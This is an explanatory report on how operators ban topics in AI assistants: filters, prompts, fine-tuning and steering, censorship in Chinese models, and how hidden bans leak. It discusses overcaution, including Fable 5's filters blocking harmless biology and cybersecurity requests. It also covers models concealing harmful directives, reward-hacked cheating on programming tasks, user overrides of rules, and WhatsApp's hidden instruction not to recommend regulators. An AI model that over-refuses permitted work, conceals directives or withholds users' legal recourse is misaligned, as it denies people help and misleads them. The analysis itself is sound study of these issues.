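A published score may not show how much a filter's results depend on how common the banned topic is. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The filter in this example has an F1 of 65% when 1% of messages are about the election, and 93% when 10% are. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. A retailer's mix of messages will be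 different, so it can't assume the same score, even if the guard model recognises the banned subject equally well.

### Combining a filter with a system prompt

Now suppose the retailer's system prompt also includes "Do not discuss the election", and that with this instruction alone the model still answers 4% of election messages, or 400 out of 10,000. If the input filter runs first, a leak happens only when the filter misses a message and the model then answers it.

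If the filter's errors and the model's errors are independent, the model leaks on 4% of the 500 messages that the filter misses, which is 20 leaks, or a leak rate of 0.2%. But if the filter and the model fail on the same messages, all 400 messages that the model would leak on without the filter could be among those 500, and the filter would prevent no leaks.

The filter and the system prompt probably fail on some of the same messages. An indirect question such as "Is it going to be close?" is hard for both, and so is a long pasted document that mentions the election once. "Who is ahead in the governor's race?" is hard for the system prompt, because the model tends strongly to answer clear questions, but it is among the easiest messages for an election filter to catch. The retailer can measure the overlap by collecting test messages that the filter misses and sending them to the model. If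 the model leaks on 15% of those, the retailer should expect 75 leaks instead of 20.

Adding layers also adds refusals, because either layer can refuse a customer. If the model needlessly refused 1% of the ordinary messages that reached it, another 9,801 customers would get no help, on top of the 9,900 whose messages the filter had already blocked.

OpenAI uses another arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. A small, fast classifier with high recall picks out messages that might be relevant, and the slower Safety Reasoner examines only those. For the retailer, a guard model would have to read 19,400 messages instead of a million. If it correctly cleared 90% of the 9,900 wrongly flagged messages and wrongly cleared 2% of the 9,500 that were about the election, the two filters together would block only 990 ordinary messages and miss 690 election messages, up from 500. Precision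 would rise from 49% to 90%. The system prompt could still stop some of the 190 election messages that the guard model wrongly cleared.

To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check while the user is getting a response and intervenes later if necessary. This is reasonable for stopping a long, harmful exchange, but it suits a topic ban less well because a single sentence about the governor's race is already a leak.

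### When retrieved documents change the verdict

All these calculations assume that the filter treats the same message the same way each time. Retrieved documents can upset that assumption, as *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* found in October 2025. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation.)

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests from seven existing test sets and paired each with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. Five guard models judged every request both with and without the passages: Meta's Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The OpenAI models were the general-purpose versions, which the researchers turned into filters with a written policy. To test output filtering, the researchers also had eight language models answer the requests, then showed each of the 54,179 replies to the guard models with and without the passages.

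On average, the guard models flipped 10.9% of their verdicts on requests and 8.4% on replies. Flip rates on requests ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about 90% of its flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Across all five models, 72% of the flips were for the worse, and the share of harmful requests that got through rose by 7.3 percentage points.

On replies, flip rates ranged from 5% to 15%. GPT-OSS-20B was the second most stable model on requests but the least stable on replies, so an operator needs to test a guard model separately on each.

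One passage caused most of the effect, and adding more made little difference. Even random Wikipedia passages changed some verdicts. In a further test on 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts flipped, and this time two thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages seem to have made the guard models more likely to label requests "safe" whether or not they were harmful, which improved accuracy on harmless requests but reduced it on harmful ones.

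Simple remedies did little. More reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's flip rate by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on replies. When allowed to reason longer, GPT-OSS-20B ran out of tokens in about 20% of cases and returned no verdict. Instructing the guard models to ignore the retrieved passages reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input filters, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse.

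These were policies against harm, and a topic ban might produce different errors. An encyclopedia passage is usually harmless, so it makes the whole text look safer. But a passage about an election is itself on the retailer's banned topic, so it could make the filter more likely to block a customer who only asked about opening hours. A page of sofa descriptions might make the filter more likely to allow a question about the governor's race.

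The retailer can avoid much of this by running the input filter on the customer's message before the software adds any documents, and by giving the output filter only the question and the reply. The filters sometimes need the earlier conversation, though, to make sense of a question like "Is it going to be close?" The study didn't test how earlier messages affect a verdict.

### Layers in a university assistant

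*Carolina Guide* describes the University of South Carolina's policy assistant, which must not recommend courses, speculate about matters such as how a petition will turn out, or handle personal information. The rule against recommending courses is close to a topic ban because it applies whatever the student's reason for asking.

The assistant enforces its limits at three stages. Before it retrieves anything, one component classifies the question and sends a standard refusal if the question is prohibited. While the model writes, instructions in the prompt and a fixed output format restrict what it can produce. After the model finishes, another component checks the draft, corrects minor violations and rejects the draft if it contains serious ones.

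The developers tested it with 30 questions:

| Type of question | Handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Asks for a course recommendation | 5 of 5 |
| Asks for speculation | 4 of 5 |
| Involves personal information | 3 of 3 |
| Risks mixing up two campuses | 0 of 1 |
| Legitimate | 14 of 15 |

The calculation excludes the remaining question because the assistant refused it only after finding no relevant documents. Among the others, the assistant refused 12 of the 14 questions it should have refused (86% recall), and 12 of its 13 refusals were correct (92% precision).

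That precision would probably be lower with real students, because half the test questions were ones the assistant should refuse. If only 1% of real questions were prohibited and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of refusals would be correct. The false-positive rate behind that estimate comes from a single mistake in 15 questions, so the true figure could be much better or worse. The test also covered the whole system at once, so it doesn't show how much each layer contributed.

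The assistant offers reworded questions to soften wrong refusals. If a student asks which courses count toward two degrees, and the filter mistakes this for a request to recommend courses, the assistant might suggest "What is the policy on double-counting courses?" This adds about 150 milliseconds. It reduces the harm from a wrong refusal, which was B in the threshold formula, but doesn't make the filter more accurate. The developers have not yet studied whether students click on the suggestions or how often they are wrong.

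### What strict filters cost

Anthropic used strict filters on a much larger scale when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Requests that triggered a classifier went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers were meant to prevent harm, but the biology filter initially worked much like a topic ban. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked.

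Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes both people who never mention biology and people who discuss it all day. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many academic fields.

Specialists noticed at once that Fable was refusing harmless requests. The Context (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* collects complaints from users, including one who was refused help with a security architect's résumé and an immunologist who said the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. These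 complaints can't establish an error rate, but the refusals they describe are the kind of mistakes one would expect from filters set to catch nearly everything in a field.

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. In the threshold formula, L is enormous if a leak could help somebody build a weapon, so the best threshold is close to zero. Sending blocked requests to a capable older model reduces B, which lowers the threshold further. A furniture retailer has no comparable reason to be strict, since a stray remark about the governor's race is embarrassing at worst.

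The trade-off appeared again in late June. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Earlier that month, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted another set of filters to new threats. It had not initially notified users when those filters acted.

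Anthropic took two months to loosen the biology filter, which required more than changing the threshold. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that biology-related fallbacks to the older model had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked.

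The cybersecurity filter followed on September 1, with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. But Anthropic had also changed the rule to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some of the reduction therefore came from the looser rule, and the announcement doesn't separate this from improvements in the classifier's accuracy. A retailer that dropped polling places from its election ban would also see fewer blocks, even if its filter still made the same mistakes about sofas.

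Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that customers' complaints about refusals were part of the reason for the change. OpenAI, by contrast, warned its users that the safeguards on its forthcoming Astra model might misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow, pause or stop their work, according to the same article.

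## What training can and cannot remove

The filters on Fable 5 worked outside the model. Fine-tuning can instead train the model itself to refuse a topic, sometimes with very few examples. But this usually changes how the model replies without removing what it knows, and the model may also start refusing subjects that nobody meant to ban.

### What each method changes

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. The developer collects questions about the subject, pairs each with a reply such as "I can't discuss the election here", and adjusts the weights to make those replies more probable. The model also refuses similar questions that weren't among the examples.

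Preference training starts from two replies to the same message, a better one and a worse one. In a common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the software compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. If p is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and p₀ is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, training increases

log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)).

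Preference training widens the gap in likelihood between a better reply and a worse one, by making the better reply more likely or the worse one less likely. For a topic ban, the worse reply can be one that leaks the banned topic, so the training directly makes leaks less likely.

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it generates text, without changing its weights. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers look for another list, w, that corresponds to a concept, and replace h with h + αw. A positive α adds the concept to the reply, and a negative α removes it.

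All these methods act on the model's reply. A model can learn to write "I can't discuss the election here" without losing any facts about the election, and nothing in the training pushes it to forget them.

Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge as well. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that a model scored 70% on a test of hazardous biology without the erasing part of the training and 37% with it. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63% to 62%. But when a different part of the training was left out, both scores dropped to about 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

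The aim there was to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on the concept. That approach suits weapons research better than news, because a model with no information about an event may deny that it happened, as Meta AI did with the Butler shooting.

### A ban the operator can name later

A developer that rents its model to thousands of operators can't train a separate copy for each operator's banned subjects. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to obey "don't talk about X" for whatever X the operator chooses. In their example, a chatbot for British universities must not discuss American ones.

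They built the training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 listed 200 everyday topics, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones.
2. GPT-4 then listed about 2,500 pairs of rivals or alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas. One member of each pair became the banned subject and the other the permitted one.
3. A second model, StableBeluga2-70B, planned and wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted subject to the banned one, so that the chatbot mentioned it in the last reply.
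4. The same model criticised that last reply, then rewrote it to drop the banned subject and return to the permitted one.
5. The researchers discarded conversations in which the banned subject came up too early, never came up, or survived the rewrite.

This produced 162,000 conversations. In each, the original last reply was the worse example and the rewrite was the better one. The team then used DPO to train two open models, OpenHermes 7B and 13B, with a system prompt that named the banned subject and its alternative. Because the banned subject varied between conversations, the models had to learn to avoid whichever subject the prompt banned. The team tested them on pairs of banned subjects and alternatives that had not appeared in training.

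These are the shares of replies that mentioned the banned subject:

| Model | No ban in the prompt | Ban in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Prompting alone did not reduce how often the original OpenHermes models mentioned the banned subject, and may have made the smaller one mention it slightly more. When users asked about the subject directly, these models sometimes answered in full, then apologised and said they weren't allowed to discuss it. Training cut the mentions by about half. It left the models' behaviour unchanged when the prompt contained no ban, and barely changed their scores on general tests.

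The trained 13B model still leaked in about one reply in seven. The conversations were meant to lead to the banned subject, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. But each ban covered a single named thing, and Castricato and colleagues left bans on whole topics, and two bans at once, to future work. Their result therefore applies better to a shop that doesn't want its assistant to mention a rival than to one that wants its assistant to avoid the election.

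With only a prompt, GPT-4 did slightly better than the trained models, and developers have since pursued that approach through hierarchy training. Judging by Vasileva's tests of word bans, the finding that a ban in the prompt achieves nothing is out of date for most models. But Rana's results with a small model show that the problem persists.

### Steering compared with a plain instruction

Steering might suppress a subject better than an instruction, since it acts on a concept instead of a word. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on four of Google's Gemma models in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. For each concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", they took 72 requests with two answers each, one ordinary and one that included the concept. They learned the list of numbers w from these examples, then reversed its sign to suppress the concept. They compared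 this with a system prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, that told the model to avoid the concept. The test requests were designed to draw the concept out.

Another model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for avoiding the concept, following the request and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean. A second test replaced the concepts with 20 simple rules, and users told the model to ignore its instructions.

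| Model and test | System prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, concepts | 1.297 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, concepts | 1.258 | 1.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B, user tries to override the rule | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B, user tries to override the rule | 0.275 | 0.734 |

Prompting suppressed concepts better than steering did, including on the two smaller models. The cruder steering method that Candussio and colleagues used also did worse than a prompt in the game of Taboo. But steering held up much better when users tried to override the rule, because it changes the model's internal state directly instead of giving it an instruction that a user's message can contradict. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions well also follow an instruction to ignore earlier ones. Hierarchy training targets this weakness, so steering's advantage against overrides would probably be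 smaller on a model like GPT-6 Astra.

These scores aren't leak rates. Each is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero, so a refusal that avoids the concept perfectly but ignores the request scores zero. To score well, a model must do the task and leave the concept out. The retailer wants that when a customer pastes in a delivery notice that mentions a rally, but it wants a refusal when a customer asks who is winning the governor's race.

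Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity. An operator that rents a model through an ordinary API doesn't have it.

### Separating trained silence from filtering

Trained topic bans are easiest to see in Chinese models, because the law bars them from discussing some subjects and many developers publish their weights. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules in force since August 2023 that prohibit generative AI services from, for example, inciting separatism or harming the nation's image. Companies must screen and retrain their models to comply.

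Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the questions and GPT-4o refused none. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Such an answer could come from training, but it could also come from missing information, since decades of censorship have removed a good deal from the Chinese text that models learn from.

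A refusal rate doesn't show whether the refusals come from the model's weights or from a filter. To find out, a researcher can download the model and run it outside the company's service. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *R1dacted*. They gathered questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, threw out any that three other models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. They counted a reply as censored if it was a refusal or a stock answer praising the Chinese government's position. About 97% of the censored replies were stock answers rather than refusals.

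They then gave the same questions to other models, again without the developers' own chat apps:

| Model | Share of questions censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (the basis for choosing the questions) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 0.1% (clear refusals only) |

QwQ-32B refused only 13 of the questions. The same model was much stricter in Alibaba's own web app, though Naseh and colleagues give no count. Much of R1's tendency to refuse is therefore in its weights, while nearly all of QwQ's refusals in the app must come from something the service adds.

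Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the blocking that services add to any refusals their models have learned. In March 2025 they asked five hosted chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, repeating each version five times. They read the data passing between the server and the browser, which showed where in the process a block happened. Of the 240 versions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

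When a service blocked a question at the input, it nearly always did so in all five attempts. Output blocks were less consistent. Of the 349 questions that a service blocked at the output, only 29 were blocked there every time, because the filter responds to the model's answer, which varies between attempts. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model wrote a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, and the service replaced it with a content warning. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the deleted answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones.

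Users sometimes saw DeepSeek's chatbot type out paragraphs on human rights violations in Xinjiang and then replace them with a suggestion to talk about something else (Fortune, 2025). The article also found the censorship far less consistent in small versions of R1 that run on a laptop. That comparison is a misleading test of filtering because the small versions are different models, and Naseh and colleagues found almost no trained censorship in them.

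A draft that appears and then vanishes suggests a filter, and so does a server error. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such errors from Alibaba's Qwen3 Max on sensitive questions about Taiwan. A plain refusal is harder to interpret because it may also come from a filter. Doubao's filter, for example, inserts a refusal that looks like any other reply.

### What the silent models still know

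When a filter deletes a correct answer, the model must have had the information. There is good evidence that models trained not to answer still have it too. In one of its few refusals, QwQ-32B covered the 1989 Tiananmen protests in its reasoning trace, including the martial law and the killings, and then declined to summarise them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning traces with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly all of them, the trace contained more words related to the question than the answer did. Naseh and colleagues got full answers from R1 to about 98% of their 10,030 questions without changing its weights.

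R1's training also taught it to refuse questions about censored topics much more reliably than other requests about them. When the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate articles that Chinese censors had removed from the internet, they saw no censorship. This shows how a trained topic ban can leak in normal use, though not what R1 knows, because the articles supplied the facts. If the retailer's model had learned only to refuse questions about the election, a customer who pasted in a news story and asked for a summary might well get one.

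R1 also censored different shares of the questions depending on the language, with 99.6% in Chinese translation, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The training evidently didn't carry over fully to languages in which it probably included few examples, so a shop with customers in several languages should test a trained ban in each of them.

### How a trained habit spreads

R1's ban missed some requests on its subject, but trained bans can also apply too broadly. Naseh and colleagues showed this by adding a few censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary examples of reasoning, then training a small Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten were the same fixed refusal.

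The model also began censoring other political subjects that the added examples didn't mention, and adding more examples made this worse. It more often answered science questions without a reasoning trace. Scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer checking only those would have missed the damage.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found similarly broad refusals in ten released models. The Chinese models refused requests about mobilising people more often than other political requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. They also refused some criticism that involved little organising. Training may not be the whole explanation, since the tests couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a model's weights or from a filter.

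The best-documented case of spreading is an unwanted habit in OpenAI's models, which kept using goblins and gremlins as metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI, 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

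During training, a reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the problem worse, because some of the model's goblin-filled replies were used as examples in later fine-tuning.

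OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. OpenAI therefore added the line Willison quoted to the system prompt of Codex, its coding agent. According to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes*, the line appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

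OpenAI gives no figures on how well the line worked, and the outside evidence is thin. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested several models with and without the Codex prompt, ten times per question. With or without the prompt, GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in an open conversation about fantasy, or when asked for a creature or a favourite word beginning with "g", so the line had nothing to suppress. GPT-5.2 gave "goblin" as its favourite word eight times in ten without the prompt and never with it, but GPT-5.4 gave "goblin" as the creature three times with the prompt and never without it. Ten tries are too few to conclude much, and the rest of the long prompt could have caused either change.

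ChatGPT mentioned goblins many times in a TidBITS writer's long conversation about a presentation, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". This doesn't show that the instruction failed, because the instruction was in Codex's prompt. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on such habits up to October 1 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

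Zhao, Wu and colleagues recreated the goblin problem in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, or to pick up one of three other habits, under 15 system prompts, producing 120 trained models. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under an unusual persona tended to stay with that persona. The further a prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

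For a retailer with its own model, this suggests that a ban trained under an ordinary customer service prompt will probably affect the model's other uses too. Earlier training also matters. The gap between a model's goblin rate under a persona and its rate elsewhere shrank from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points when Zhao and colleagues trained the model on goblins without a system prompt before training it under that persona.

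One tested remedy is an extra penalty during training for changing the model's usual behaviour. In one experiment, it cut cheating on programming tasks from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%, and the model still got better at the tasks. Nobody has yet reported whether the penalty would keep a trained topic ban from spreading to other topics.

Another of their experiments shows why a line in a prompt may only partly fix a trained habit. They trained Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26%, while the original model accepted none when given the same prompt.

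### Why training suits old subjects better than news

Even if thirty examples are enough, fine-tuning is too slow for breaking news, because the developer also has to check for gaps in the ban and for damage to the model's other behavior. OpenAI first saw the goblin problem clearly in November, and a model it released the following spring still had it.

The Taiwan experiment probably also makes training a model to refuse a topic look easier than it would be for news. Qwen's earlier training had already covered Taiwan, so a few examples could teach it to recognise related questions. For a new event such as the Butler shooting, the examples would first have to teach the model which questions were about the event, and it might learn to refuse questions about Trump, or about shootings in general.

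Someone also has to lift a ban once it is no longer needed. Meta left its refusals in place too long, even though it apparently could end them with an update. A ban trained into a model takes more training to undo, and copies that people have already downloaded will keep it unless their owners retrain them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* distinguishes filters, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which go wherever the model goes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have removed much of R1's censorship, in one case by editing the weights most associated with it.

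The search company Perplexity retrained R1 using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. The retrained model, R1-1776, censored none of its answers to Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. But the retraining may have suppressed the old refusals without removing them. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that a smaller R1-1776 model refused political topics again when it ran in a compressed 8-bit form. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API was using the compressed version, while its developers had evaluated the uncompressed one.

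## How a hidden ban becomes visible to users

People using DeepSeek's chatbot could tell that some subjects were off limits because they saw its answers disappear. Most bans are less conspicuous, and some operators want to keep them that way. For example, a retailer fighting a lawsuit over its bunk beds may want its assistant to avoid the subject without letting customers know the lawsuit exists. An oddly specific refusal or a reasoning trace that mentions the rule can reveal such a ban. Users can also learn of it if the instructions become public, even if the chatbot has always obeyed them.

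### Refusals that are too specific

Suppose a customer asks whether a bunk bed is safe for a four-year-old, and the assistant replies, "I can't discuss the bunk bed lawsuit." The customer hadn't heard of any lawsuit. Although the assistant gave no details, she now knows the lawsuit exists, which is what the retailer most wanted to keep quiet.

A vaguer refusal can also be revealing if the assistant answers everything else. How revealing it is depends on how likely the assistant would be to refuse without a ban:

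odds of a ban after the refusal = odds before × P(refusal if there is a ban) / P(refusal if there is none).

Suppose the customer initially sees a 5% chance that the retailer has banned discussion of the lawsuit. If the assistant would refuse 90% of the time with a ban and 3% without one, a single refusal raises her estimate to about 61%. If the retailer instead uses an allow-list, the assistant refuses questions about lawsuits, football and the weather in the same words. A refusal is then about equally likely whether or not anyone has thought about the lawsuit, so her estimate stays near 5%.

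Users find hidden bans informally by comparing what a chatbot will answer with what it refuses. They worked out part of ChatGPT's list of blocked names by trying different names, and Trump's supporters noticed that Meta AI would describe Harris's campaign but not the shooting at Trump's rally in Butler. These comparisons can mislead, though, because a refusal may come from the model itself rather than from a hidden instruction.

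### What reasoning traces give away

A model that reasons before answering may discuss the rule in its trace, even if the operator has told it not to. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) measures how often this happens.

One experiment used 100 pairs of system prompts for assistants with an expert persona, such as an investment adviser. In each pair, one prompt contained a harmless directive, such as always using metric units, and the other contained a harmful one, such as promoting a fictional investment product or inserting a vulnerability into code. Every prompt also banned phrases like "based on my instructions" or "system prompt". Eight open-weight models answered the same user question under both prompts, four times each.

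A keyword detector then searched the traces for 25 patterns. It counted a disclosure if the model referred to its instructions or to the rule against mentioning them. On 120 traces that the researchers had labelled, the detector raised no false alarms but missed 28% of the disclosures, so the true rates are probably higher than these:

| Model | Disclosed with a harmless directive | Disclosed with a harmful directive |
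|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (60 of the pairs) | 32.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.0% | 7.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-5.1 mostly followed the rule against mentioning instructions, but Kimi K2.6 broke it almost every time. In the two smaller Qwen models, most disclosures were reminders to follow that rule, such as "Make sure not to use any of the forbidden phrases". An operator that adds "never reveal this rule" to a topic ban therefore gives the model a second rule that it might disclose.

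The study's main claim is that models disclose harmful directives more often than harmless ones. The keyword counts alone are only moderately convincing evidence for this. After a correction for testing eight models, the difference is statistically significant only for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers also report a clear effect across five models combined, but they chose those five because each showed some sign of it.

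In a second, stronger test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read each trace without seeing the system prompt, rated how suspicious it was, and guessed the hidden directive. For all eight models, its ratings distinguished traces produced under harmful directives from ordinary reasoning better than they distinguished traces produced under harmless ones. Where the keyword detector had found nothing, Gemini still named the specific target of the harmful directive 82% of the time and of the harmless one 72% of the time. In runs with no directive, only 12% of its guesses happened to match the one planted in the other runs.

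Gemini's suspicion by itself was a poor guide. It flagged 5% of the directive-free traces from Qwen3-14B but 87.5% of those from Kimi K2.6.

The final answers also revealed directives, though less often than the traces did. On a matched set of items, Gemini identified the directive 81% of the time from the trace and 58% of the time from the answer alone.

None of these directives was a topic ban, which matters most for that last figure. An order to promote a product puts the product's name in the answer, while a successful ban only keeps something out, so an outsider would probably recover fewer bans from answers. A reasoning model's trace is more likely to reveal a ban, because the model has to identify the question as covered by the ban in order to obey it, and the natural way to do that is to write it down.

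Whether a directive becomes visible may depend more on how well it suits the assistant's persona than on how harmful it is. In a follow-up with two of the models, Shi and colleagues varied harm and fit separately. Poor fit strongly predicted suspicion, and harm had no clear effect once they accounted for fit. However, judges rated the harmful directives that suited the persona as only mildly harmful, so the test didn't fully separate harm from fit. If the result holds for bans, a support assistant that must withhold useful help is more likely to show signs of conflict in its trace than a furniture assistant that must avoid politics.

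The researchers also tried steering models toward or away from hiding, using the average difference in internal activity between prompts with and without an instruction to hide the goal. In MiniMax-M2.5, this changed how often the traces mentioned instructions but barely changed how suspicious they looked:

| Steering | Keyword detector found a disclosure | Gemini flagged the trace |
|---|---|---|
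| Away from hiding | 43.8% | 92.5% |
| None | 37.5% | 94.4% |
| Toward hiding | 21.9% | 91.9% |

With steering, the models followed their directives at about the same rate as before, though the sample was small. The effect on wording was much weaker in Qwen3-14B, and Gemini again flagged nearly everything. Steering removed some of the telltale phrases but left the reasoning that revealed the directive. An operator that wants to prevent this leak would do better to hide the trace from customers, as many already do.

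### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

Hiding the trace doesn't help if the operator publishes the instructions by accident, as WhatsApp did in 2026. On October 8, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, found instructions to an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that didn't appear on screen. The company then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them (Saltman, 2026, *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*).

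Most of the chatbot instructions that WhatsApp hid in its help pages were routine. One was never to suggest entering a false age, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026). But the page on deleting an account included this instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

The order applied to people who had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp lets users delete an account only in the app on their main phone, so these people can't do it themselves. The chatbot had to tell them that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days (365 in the United States). It was not allowed to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account for them, or that they could use another phone with an active number.

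A second block of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, was closer to a topic ban. Once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court, the chatbot was not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or "reference, cite, or interpret data protection or privacy regulations", even if the user brought those regulations up. It was to send the user to a qualified lawyer instead.

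WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe discloses more. It includes users' right to complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority, which comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Nobody has shown whether the chatbot followed its instructions. Redact read them but did not test the chatbot's answers, so the case is good evidence of what WhatsApp wanted but can't be used to estimate a leak rate. The placement of the rules gives some reason to doubt that the chatbot always followed them. If it retrieves help pages in the usual way, the order about regulators would have reached the model only when the search returned the page containing it. A user who described the same problem in different words might have got an answer generated without the rule.

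If the chatbot did obey, some users could have noticed without Redact's help. A user discussing their GDPR rights would have found that the chatbot stopped talking about those rights as soon as the user mentioned a lawyer.

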